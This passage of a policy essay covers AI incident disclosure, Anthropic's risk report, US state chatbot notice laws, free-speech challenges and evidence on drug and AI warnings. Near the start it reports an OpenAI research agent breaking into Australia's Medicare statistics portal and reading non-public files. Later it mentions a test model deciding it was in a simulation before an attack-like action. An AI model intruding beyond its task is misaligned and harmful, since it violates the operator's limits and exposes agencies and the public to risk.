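The dates are much more certain for a breach in Australia. On 19 June 2026, local time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that it accessed public and non-public files. In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident, which *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses to reconstruct what happened.

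OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after the email arrived.

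OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done for up to 54 days, and it then knew for at least another 29 days without telling Services Australia. It may have needed some of that time to check what the agent had reached. But the agency could not start fixing the flaw until it heard about it, and anyone else who found the flaw before then could presumably have used it. This is the best-documented delay in any of these AI cases, and outsiders can measure it only because a senator asked for the government's correspondence.

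The email's framing and destination were more of a problem than its facts. OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability" and wrote that its model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions". A hurried reader might take this for a routine tip about a flaw, not notice of a break-in. OpenAI did disclose the access in the lines that followed, writing that the model had read parts of internal files and created a small test file, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

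Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice and that the way it did so was also unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had notified the affected organisations and was giving them technical information. The reply does not explain the month between recording the breach and sending the email. Albanese's own government was partly at fault for the nine days it took the news to reach his office.

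### Damaging findings that Anthropic published

Developers sometimes disclose their own failures. In its risk report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had not applied its bioweapon filters to conversations on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so nobody reviewed the traffic at the time.

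Anthropic later used one of its models to search the transcripts. Staff read the 62 transcripts that were flagged as high risk and did not come from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real risk. But the company wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere, and it raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

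The February rating was too favourable, but on the known facts Anthropic did not deliberately soften it. The company wrote that it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, which suggests an oversight. This judgement would change if someone responsible for the report had known that the filters were off. Anthropic was also slow to correct the rating. It closed the gap in April, but if the August report was its first correction, the old rating stood for about four more months.

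*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists other embarrassing disclosures. Anthropic had accidentally let its models' written reasoning influence their training rewards, which makes that reasoning a less reliable guide to misbehaviour. It had also repeatedly trained models on transcripts it meant to exclude. Mowshowitz would have expected mistakes at least this bad, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He found Anthropic's report mildly reassuring, unless the company had left out the worst. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

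No law required this much detail. Anthropic had promised in its own safety policy to publish such reports every three to six months, but a much less detailed document would have met that promise. Its candour is good evidence that commercial pressure does not always discourage disclosure. A company that markets itself on safety may gain credibility by admitting mistakes, and Anthropic says it also wants other developers to look for the same gaps.

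Anthropic's risk report disclosed the most about failures the company had already fixed, and it redacted one incident in full. Anthropic had asked its model Mythos 5 to check the draft against internal records, and it published the resulting review. The review rated the redacted incident among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave. It also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the rating for misalignment. Risk reports seldom disclose disagreements over ratings such as "low".

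In the August report, Anthropic also changed its threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The change may be an improvement if the old wording was too vague to apply, but a finding that might have met the old threshold does not meet the new one. As in OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the company interpreted a rule that it had written and could rewrite. Anthropic did at least publish the finding next to the new wording, so readers can disagree with its interpretation.

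A warning can also be missing because the company has not looked for the problem. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, noted in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the earliest of several incidents in the company's tests occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. In one incident, a model correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find its own incidents.

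## Warnings shown to users: who sets the words and whether they work

US state legislatures have begun to dictate some of the text shown to chatbot users. Unlike a drug label, this text has to work without a doctor's help. A doctor who reads the boxed warning on Zoloft can ask a 17-year-old about earlier suicidal thoughts, choose another treatment, or prescribe the drug and book a visit for the following week. A 17-year-old using a chatbot may be alone. The text has to catch the user's attention, make sense and suggest something to do, and often nobody is there to notice if it fails.

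### The notices that states require

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), the business that offers the companion must tell users that they are "not communicating with a human". The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

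An earlier bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), would have fixed the exact words of the warning and required bold capitals of at least sixteen point. Users would have read that the companion was a computer program and "unable to feel human emotion". The enacted law sets the message but lets the operator phrase it. This is probably wise, because only the legislature could correct a badly chosen sentence in a statute.

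In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), state assembly member Alex Bores said that people know they are talking to software but start to respond as if it were a person. He expected the notice to interrupt this growing attachment. A test of the notice should therefore measure attachment, not whether users can state that the companion is an AI.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, has applied since January 2026. SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, replaces SB 243's rules for minors with longer ones.

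| Law | Message | Who sees it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| New York | The user is not communicating with a human | Every user, at the start and every three hours |
| California, SB 243 | The chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" | Users, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled |
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors" | Every user, in the app or on the site |
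| California, SB 243, until the end of 2026 | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | Users the operator knows are minors, every three hours |
| California, SB 1119, from July 2027 | The child is interacting with AI, in language that suits a child | Children, periodically during long sessions |

None of these messages has all four parts of a warning. "Not human" is a disclosure, since users must work out why it matters. The suitability notice at least hints at a hazard, but parents who read it don't learn what might happen or which minors are at risk. Both states also require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many of these referrals they issued, but that count won't show whether anyone called.

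The two California laws also leave a gap. SB 1119 removes the three-hour reminder for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its own notice for children does not become compulsory until 1 July. Operators may well keep the old reminder in the meantime, but the laws do not appear to require this.

Ten other states have passed similar laws. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compared all twelve shortly before California adopted SB 1119. The laws of Hawaii, New York and California were already in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

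All twelve states require some disclosure that the user is talking to an AI system, and a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. All except New York and Rhode Island add protections for minors, such as parental controls or measures against sexual content and emotional manipulation. Washington requires operators to stop chatbots from claiming to be human to anyone, while several states forbid this only with minors. Oregon tells operators to draw on clinical best practice when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Connecticut bars operators from offering minors an AI companion if they could reasonably foresee that it was capable of certain harmful interactions.

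The laws can also apply to products that nobody markets as companions. California's definition covers a system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that this definition likely includes some general-purpose chatbots.

### California's audits of chatbots for children

SB 1119 comes closest to requiring someone outside the company to check protections for users. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators that admit children to assess the risks of a new or substantially modified companion chatbot before releasing it. These include the risk of severe psychological harm, which California's law on frontier developers largely does not cover. An independent auditor must then check whether the operator has complied.

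The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's release if that comes later. Further audits follow every two years. The operator must also commission one before it releases a substantial modification that its own assessment links to a higher risk for children. This last rule gives the operator an incentive to find no increase in risk, since it then avoids the cost and delay of an audit.

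The auditor may see all documents reasonably necessary for the audit, but the operator can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must describe the operator's protections, the tests of whether they work, and any material departures from the law. The statute contains two versions of these rules, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 2027. If it does not, SB 1119 itself forbids financial ties between the auditor and the operator, bars payment that depends on the result, and requires the lead auditor to certify the findings under penalty of perjury.

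The operator need only post a "high-level summary" of that report on its website, within 90 days of receiving it. It must also send the state attorney general a more detailed summary, which a company officer confirms is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can demand the full report only for cause, and must then keep it confidential. According to digests preserved by CalMatters (2026), earlier versions of the bill required the auditor to send every report to the attorney general, who would publish a yearly account of them. The legislature dropped both requirements.

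The operator therefore writes every account of the audit that parents are likely to read. An auditor who found a serious weakness could not make the company describe it prominently, and a vague summary might give the attorney general no reason to ask for more. METR, despite depending on Anthropic's goodwill, could at least publish criticism in its own words. Until 2032, the audit rules also exempt operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which may leave out many small companionship apps.

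The law's less prominent testing requirement may help users more. By January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features in their interfaces. Disclosures to children must also be "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood" by them. The required tests cover safety features and controls more than the wording of warnings, but an operator could easily test both at once. Negligent violations of the law can cost up to $5,000 per affected child, and intentional ones up to $15,000.

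### How far a state can compel a company to warn

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, so a company can challenge a mandatory warning in court. The outcome depends largely on which test the judge applies, and *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three.

| Test | What it covers | What the state must show | Usual result |
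|---|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without an undue burden | Most laws survive |
| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Laws can survive |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Laws rarely survive |

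The easiest legal test for a required warning to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. A required product warning looks similar because it also adds information the seller left out, and for decades courts mostly treated such warnings leniently.

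In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court gave more weight to the word "uncontroversial". California had required licensed clinics, including ones that opposed abortion, to tell patients about state-sponsored services that included abortion. The court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice went beyond the terms of the clinics' own services and abortion was a controversial topic. The majority added that it did not question health and safety warnings that courts had long considered permissible. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026), the court again treated factual, noncontroversial disclosures as an exception to its usual rules on speech.

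Lower courts have disagreed about whether a scientific dispute makes a warning controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's notice about radiation from phones carried in pockets, although scientists disagreed about the danger. In *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023), the same court blocked California's cancer warning for glyphosate, the weedkiller in the Roundup cases. It said that consumers would misunderstand the legal meaning of "known to cause cancer", and that calling a substance carcinogenic without a strong scientific consensus is controversial. Few people still dispute in good faith that smoking causes disease, and the Fifth Circuit found the federal government's new cigarette warnings "both factual and uncontroversial".

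#### Colorado's notices on social media

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have made large social media platforms inform users under 18 about the effects of social media on the developing brain and on their health. A platform could design its own method or use a pop-up. The pop-up would appear after an hour's use in a day, or during use between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and repeat every 30 minutes. Peer-reviewed research or a state collection of sources had to support the information. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and YouTube, sued.

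Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked the requirement before it took effect, in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). He concluded that the notices were probably not commercial speech, because they were not advertisements, they concerned social media in general rather than a particular product, and the platforms had no economic motive to provide them. He therefore applied strict scrutiny instead of *Zauderer*. He accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in informing young people, but found that it could have educated them itself or encouraged the platforms to warn them voluntarily. Although the platforms could choose their own words, he found that the law still required them to deliver the state's message.

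His point about economic motive is too broad. It would also count against cigarette warnings, since no company profits from a notice that discourages customers. His stronger argument was that platforms posting the notices would be giving an opinion on a disputed question about a whole category of services.

Colorado appealed, arguing in August that the notices were warnings about a commercial product and that the state of the research did not prevent them from being factual (Colorado Attorney General, 2026). But the attorney general dropped the appeal on 2 December, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026). The foundation had filed a brief against the law and counts the outcome as a victory. The appeals court will not decide whether Martínez was right.

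A court may rule on Minnesota's health warnings for social media, which NetChoice challenged in April 2026. NetChoice says the warnings force platforms to express "the government's preferred message" (MPR News, 2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) compares the platforms to tobacco companies that denied risks they knew about. The comparison helps Minnesota most if the state can show what the platforms knew, because a company can't easily call a fact controversial when its own staff have accepted it.

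#### The first AI case

xAI has challenged a California law, AB 2013, that makes developers publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block it. His opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), treats the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. A user might want to know, for example, whether a developer had trained its model on medical data.

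Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief in May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

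The Supreme Court may change the rules first. In June it asked the federal government for its view on drug companies' challenge to an Oregon law that makes them report information about their prices. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, explains that such requests are rare and suggest the court is considering the case. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*, the companies ask whether a state can escape strict scrutiny merely by aiming to correct "information asymmetries" about a product, which is the aim of almost every warning.

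California's SB 1119 could also face a legal challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a state law that required online businesses to report on the risks their services posed to children, because the reports forced them to give opinions about harmful content. SB 1119 also requires assessments of risks to children. The state can reply that a chatbot operator would be assessing its own product rather than other people's posts, but that argument depends partly on whether courts regard a chatbot's answers as a product.

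#### Two warnings put to the test

Suppose a state had required OpenAI to show this warning to users of the first GPT-5 reasoning model: "In the developer's tests, this model answered 40% of short factual questions wrongly when it could not search the web." The requirement would probably survive a legal challenge, because the warning concerns a particular product, helps people decide when to rely on it, and uses the company's own figure. OpenAI's best objection would be that users might take 40% for the everyday error rate. The warning therefore needs to say that the model could not search the web, because a true number that misleads people may not count as purely factual.

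A required warning that "AI companions harm children's mental health" would be unlikely to survive a court challenge. It generalises about many different products, asserts a causal link that researchers still dispute, and makes each company repeat the state's conclusion. A judge who followed Martínez would apply strict scrutiny, and one who followed the glyphosate ruling would probably call the warning controversial. Even the notice in New York's abandoned bill might have faced legal difficulty, since philosophers disagree about whether a machine could feel emotion.

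These rulings conflict with the way drug labels work. A drug company must add a warning once there is reasonable evidence for it, even if there is no scientific consensus. If courts demanded consensus before a state could require an AI warning, the warning would arrive later than the equivalent one for a drug. A state can reduce the problem by requiring companies to report a result, such as how often a model failed a specified test, instead of a conclusion. That is safer but could still fail in court, as did the more qualified versions of the glyphosate warning that California proposed.

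### Whether drug warnings change behaviour

A warning can satisfy a court without affecting anyone. Researchers have studied the effects of drug warnings for far longer than those of AI warnings. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina et al., 2012) reviewed 49 studies of 16 drugs or drug classes. About a third of the studies concerned antidepressants.

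Some FDA warnings had strong and immediate effects, but many had delayed effects or none. When the agency advised closer monitoring of patients, doctors usually prescribed less of the drug, while monitoring rose only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced prescriptions for other groups. Most of the studies relied on insurance and pharmacy records, which show what patients received but not whether a doctor had read the warning or discussed it with them.

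Doctors evidently find it easier to avoid a drug than to follow detailed instructions for using it safely. The same may be true of chatbot users. Checking every medical answer against a reliable source takes effort, so some people who see a warning advising this will either ignore it or stop asking the chatbot about their health.

#### The antidepressant warning and youth suicide

In 2004 the FDA ordered the boxed warning that Zoloft and other antidepressants carry. Researchers still disagree about whether the warning did more good than harm.

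*Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior after FDA Warnings and Media Coverage* (Lu and colleagues, 2014) used records from 11 US health plans to compare trends before and after the warnings. By the second year, antidepressant use was 31.0% lower among adolescents than the earlier trend predicted, 24.3% lower among young adults, and 14.5% lower among older adults, whom the warning did not cover. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, the study's stand-in for suicide attempts, were 21.7% higher among adolescents (about two extra per 100,000 people) and 33.7% higher among young adults (about four extra per 100,000). Deaths by suicide did not change in any age group.

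Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, defended the boxed warning. They argued that poisoning with psychiatric drugs is a poor measure of suicide attempts, and that studies of whole populations cannot outweigh randomised trials in which the drugs raised the risk. They also pointed out that youth suicide later rose along with antidepressant prescriptions, the opposite of what the critics' explanation would predict.

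Soumerai and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*. They reviewed the 11 studies whose designs they considered strong enough and found fewer visits and diagnoses for depression, less treatment, and more poisonings and suicides after the warnings. The review is not fully independent of the earlier study, since Soumerai and Lu worked on both.

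The fall in prescriptions is well established, including among adults the warning did not cover. The effect on suicide is much less certain, because many other things changed for young people in those years and a before-and-after comparison cannot account for them all. The trials mostly recorded suicidal thoughts and behaviour among people who took the drugs, whereas the population studies also included people who were never treated because a doctor or parent was afraid. An accurate warning could in principle protect people who take the drugs while harming those who go untreated because of it.

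An AI warning could have a similar side effect. A notice that frightened distressed teenagers away from a chatbot might protect some from a bad reply but leave others with nobody to talk to. Which effect is larger depends on what the teenagers would do instead, which an operator cannot learn by counting how many people closed the app.

### What experiments with AI warnings have found

Researchers can test a chatbot warning more easily than a drug warning, because they can randomly assign people to see different versions. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) recruited 400 people to solve logic problems from a law school entrance test or estimate quantities in pictures. Participants answered each question alone, saw an AI model's advice, then answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, some saw it with the uncertain parts highlighted, and others saw an explanation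 that did not state the final answer.

These changes made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but generally did not make them better at telling wrong advice from right. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly trusting or distrusting the AI.

A warning that produces general distrust can make people less accurate. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly and a user alone would get 60% right. If a disclaimer makes the user ignore the model on 100 questions chosen roughly at random, the user gets about 60 right instead of 80. The disclaimer would help only if people ignored the model mainly where it was wrong, or if they used a better source instead. The medical disclaimers that have become rarer since 2022 have the same weakness when they appear on good and bad answers alike.

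Statements of uncertainty within an answer can be more selective. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people medical questions and, in most conditions, answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers of their own. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Small changes in wording can matter, which is a reason to test the exact sentence before a regulator or company adopts it.

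A model's expressions of doubt are useful only if they match its real chance of error. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated how accurate models' answers were, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people judged its accuracy better. A model trained to sound confident could undo the effect of a cautious notice on the same screen.

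Sources may also help, since a link gives users a way to act on the advice to "check important info". *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when those answers came with sources.

The evidence for the notices that the state laws require is weaker. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and others saw no label. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 92% of the participants who saw a label believed it, but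 the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were.

This experiment tested a single political message, not months of conversation with a companion, so it does not refute Bores's theory about attachment. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue in *Reminders That Chatbots Are Not Human Are Risky* that the notices could hurt some users. People may confide in a chatbot because it is not a person who could judge them, and reminding an isolated person that their only confidant is not human could deepen their distress. The paper draws on related research and did not test the notices, but the possible harm is serious enough that states should have sought a trial before requiring them.

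All these experiments have similar limits. Most participants were adults who answered short questions online, with little at stake and no history with the chatbot. The results are better evidence of whether a student will copy a wrong answer than of whether a lonely teenager will call a hotline. A developer could run a better test on its own product by randomly varying a notice among consenting users and measuring whether they checked an answer or contacted a crisis service.

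### When there are too many warnings

Each extra warning also takes some attention from the others. *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling* (Duke, Friedlin and Ryan, 2011) used software to count the adverse reactions listed on more than 5,600 US drug labels. The average label listed about 70, commonly prescribed drugs averaged about 100, and one label had 525. The study did not test whether long lists made doctors overlook anything. But nobody can keep 525 reactions in mind, and the few that should change a prescription look much like the rest.

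Pop-up warnings about drugs offer more direct evidence. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of the alerts that appear when doctors prescribe by computer, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of these decisions were surely correct, because the software often warned about interactions that did not matter for the patient. But doctors who get used to dismissing irrelevant alerts may also dismiss an important one out of habit.

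Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 medical answers, 20 of which contain a dangerous mistake. If every answer carries a warning, only 2% of the warnings are relevant, and a user who checks a few answers and finds nothing wrong will reasonably stop checking. Now suppose the operator can identify 50 riskier answers that include 15 of the 20 dangerous ones. If only those 50 carry the warning, it is relevant 30% of the time, which gives users a good reason to take it seriously. Five dangerous answers would be missed, but the operator could keep a less prominent general notice on the other 950.

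People pay less attention to a warning they have seen repeatedly, even when its content is important. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply after the second viewing of the same warning, but it dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing. An AI companion that displays "not human" in the same grey box every three hours may therefore train its users to ignore that box. If the operator later discovers that the companion's safeguards fail in long conversations, it should display the warning about this somewhere else.

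Drug labels rank hazards and strictly limit what may go in the boxed warning, so that serious risks stand out from routine ones. The state chatbot laws have no common ranking, and each legislature can add a notice without removing one. A company could comply with all of them and still hide a serious risk by placing the warning among routine notices.

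## The arguments over who should have the final say

Warnings compete for attention, so somebody has to decide which risks come first and how strongly to describe them. The FDA does this for drug labels, and developers mostly do it for AI models. The main argument for giving a regulator the final say over AI warnings has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer knows most about its model, so it should write the first draft.
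2. The developer gains from milder text.
3. Milder text can lead to harm.
4. A regulator can judge the text competently and in time.
5. Therefore the developer should draft the warning and a regulator should decide.

The developer's interest in mild warnings is a reason to give the final say to an outsider, but not necessarily to a regulator. Even a competent regulator can have bad motives, such as a wish to please the president. The argument for a regulator therefore works only if it would be more impartial than the developer and at least as good a judge as any other outsider.

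### What the developer knows

The developer ran most of the tests, but because it also drafts the warnings, it can leave out anything it doesn't want discussed. Drug regulators limit this by demanding the underlying data. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that the FDA adds its own analysis to the data companies supply and sometimes reaches a different conclusion.

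Developers and deployers know different things about a model's risks. A developer may know how often its model mishandles conversations about self-harm, but the business that runs a companionship app knows how many of its users are 14. The developer is therefore better placed to write the system card, and the deployer to write most user notices.

Some warnings don't depend on what a company knows about its own product. Kenvue, the maker of Tylenol, told the FDA in its *Comment to Docket No. FDA-2025-P-4153* (2025) that federal rules require the same sentence on every nonprescription drug that the body absorbs: "If pregnant or breast-feeding, ask a health professional before use." A regulator could write a similar sentence about factual errors for every chatbot, but a sentence that fits them all would probably be as vague as the line already at the bottom of the ChatGPT screen.

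### Whether developers gain from milder warnings

Drug companies usually prefer milder warnings, if Jenkins's experience at the FDA is a fair guide. Fear of lawsuits can make them warn too much, but this seems to happen mostly with minor risks.

Developers may also have a reason to exaggerate some dangers, because alarming claims can help sell an AI model. If a developer warns that its model can find and exploit software flaws better than most experts, a software company learns that the model is very good with code. Drug companies have no real equivalent, since side effects such as liver damage don't make a drug more appealing.

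This objection applies only to dangers that come from a model's power. A warning that a chatbot invents facts or gives bad answers to suicidal teenagers is unlikely to attract customers. OpenAI listed Astra's hacking ability among the most important facts about that model, while Anthropic left Fable 5.1's self-harm score out of its summary. Two documents from different companies are thin evidence, and both choices have innocent explanations, but they fit the idea that developers find some dangers easier to publicise than others. The premise about milder text holds for harms to users. For dangerous capabilities, a reviewer should also check for exaggeration.

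### Harm from warnings that are too mild or too strong

Many people ignore warnings, so making one milder may sometimes make no difference. But a warning can work even if few people read it. For example, an engineer who learns from a system card that a model needs extra instructions about self-harm can add them and protect everyone who uses the finished product.

A warning that is too strong can also do harm, as critics of the boxed warning on antidepressants believe it did. This is a reason to choose a decision-maker that is accountable for warnings that are too strong as well as too weak, as a regulator is supposed to be.

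Regulators may be too cautious. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky argues for a drug-style regulator but concedes that officials get blamed for approving a bad drug and have little incentive to take risks. The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, and she considers regulators' caution one of the main causes. Excess caution matters less for warnings than for approvals, because people can still use a product whose warning is too strong.

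Javorsky's best example of a good regulator is Frances Kelsey. In 1960, in her first month at the FDA, she received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries. She refused to approve it because the evidence of safety was inadequate, despite dozens of visits from the American company that wanted to sell it. Reports of severe birth defects then came from Europe, where the drug harmed thousands of children. The case is a strong argument for letting a regulator block a product but a weaker one for letting it edit warnings, because nobody could have written an adequate warning about birth defects that doctors had not yet discovered.

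### Whether a regulator could judge the text in time

In drug approval, a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that this process depends on several conditions that advanced AI does not clearly meet.

| Condition | Drugs | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | Other people can change a model's risks by retraining it or connecting it to new tools |
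| Measurable risks | Mostly familiar harms, such as liver damage, studied in many patients | Some harms that nobody has yet seen, with no reliable way to estimate their probability |
| Visible testing | Companies register their trials, and hospitals and outside scientists take part | Companies often test in private and keep uneven records |
| Detectable violations | Doctors and insurers would notice an unapproved drug | Small or foreign laboratories may escape notice, though the largest training runs need conspicuous amounts of computing power |

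They think the greatest obstacle may be the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Testers can search only for dangers they have thought of. Financial regulators had the same problem before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave better in a test than in use. Even the FDA struggles to get evidence after it approves a drug. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

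These objections are strong against a regulator that decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but weaker against one that decides whether a warning is accurate. It may be impossible to calculate the chance that a model will help cause a pandemic, but a competent reader can see when a summary omits a failed test or states a guess as a fact. METR took two weeks to send Anthropic its criticisms of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. That work did not require a ten-month review, though METR was examining only one argument about one kind of risk, and the model was already on sale.

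Judging a warning's text is easier than judging a model's safety, but enforcing that judgement may be harder. Drug companies accept the FDA's wording largely because the agency can keep their products off the market. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company wants the agency's good opinion because it will need approval for its next product. AI developers release models so often that a regulator with the power to delay them would have great influence. Without that power, the regulator would need another serious penalty because, as AI Now warns, large technology companies can treat ordinary fines as a business expense.

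Supporters of drug-style rules disagree about where to apply them. AI Now concludes that the rules suit finished applications better than the underlying models, because a product with a particular purpose is easier to test. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on interviews with 20 experts, recommends requiring approval for models as well, because a flaw in a model can spread to every product built on it. The two positions are fairly compatible on warnings. One regulator could review the warnings developers give deployers, while existing medical or financial regulators could review those shown to users of AI products in their fields.

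The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that compliance costs could favour large companies and that regulators may rely too heavily on the industry's expertise. It recommends paying for independent academic and government experts, partly through compulsory industry fees. But AI Now notes that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay its fees, which may give those companies influence over the agency.

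A mistake by an AI regulator could also have wider effects than one by the FDA, because most chatbot users have no equivalent of a doctor or insurer to act as a second check. Doctors can decline to prescribe a drug whose label seems too optimistic, and AI Now points out that insurers can refuse to pay for it.

Carpenter and Ezell don't regard these obstacles as permanent. Under the 1906 drug law, the federal government could act only once a medicine was on the market. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. AI regulation could develop the same way, with disclosure rules first and stronger powers later. But those powers would come too late if the first severe harm were irreversible.

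### Whether a regulator would be independent

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2026 that the federal review of AI models had already become a licensing system in disguise. The June 2026 executive order called the review voluntary, but when Anthropic expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down, and Fable was unavailable for weeks.

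Cato said that officials relied on verbal evidence, published no standard for a safe model and offered no formal appeal, and that Anthropic therefore had to negotiate in private. Cato also predicted that companies that refused testing would probably face retaliation. Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model, so the episode is weak evidence for that prediction and better evidence that a company can cooperate and still not know what the government will do.

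Cato also opposes drug-style approval, but concedes that a system created by Congress would have to explain its decisions publicly and allow appeals. Its criticism therefore applies most strongly to officials who act without legal rules. The FDA has such rules, but two of its labelling decisions in 2025 raised doubts about how well those rules protect the evidence from politics.

#### Acetaminophen in pregnancy

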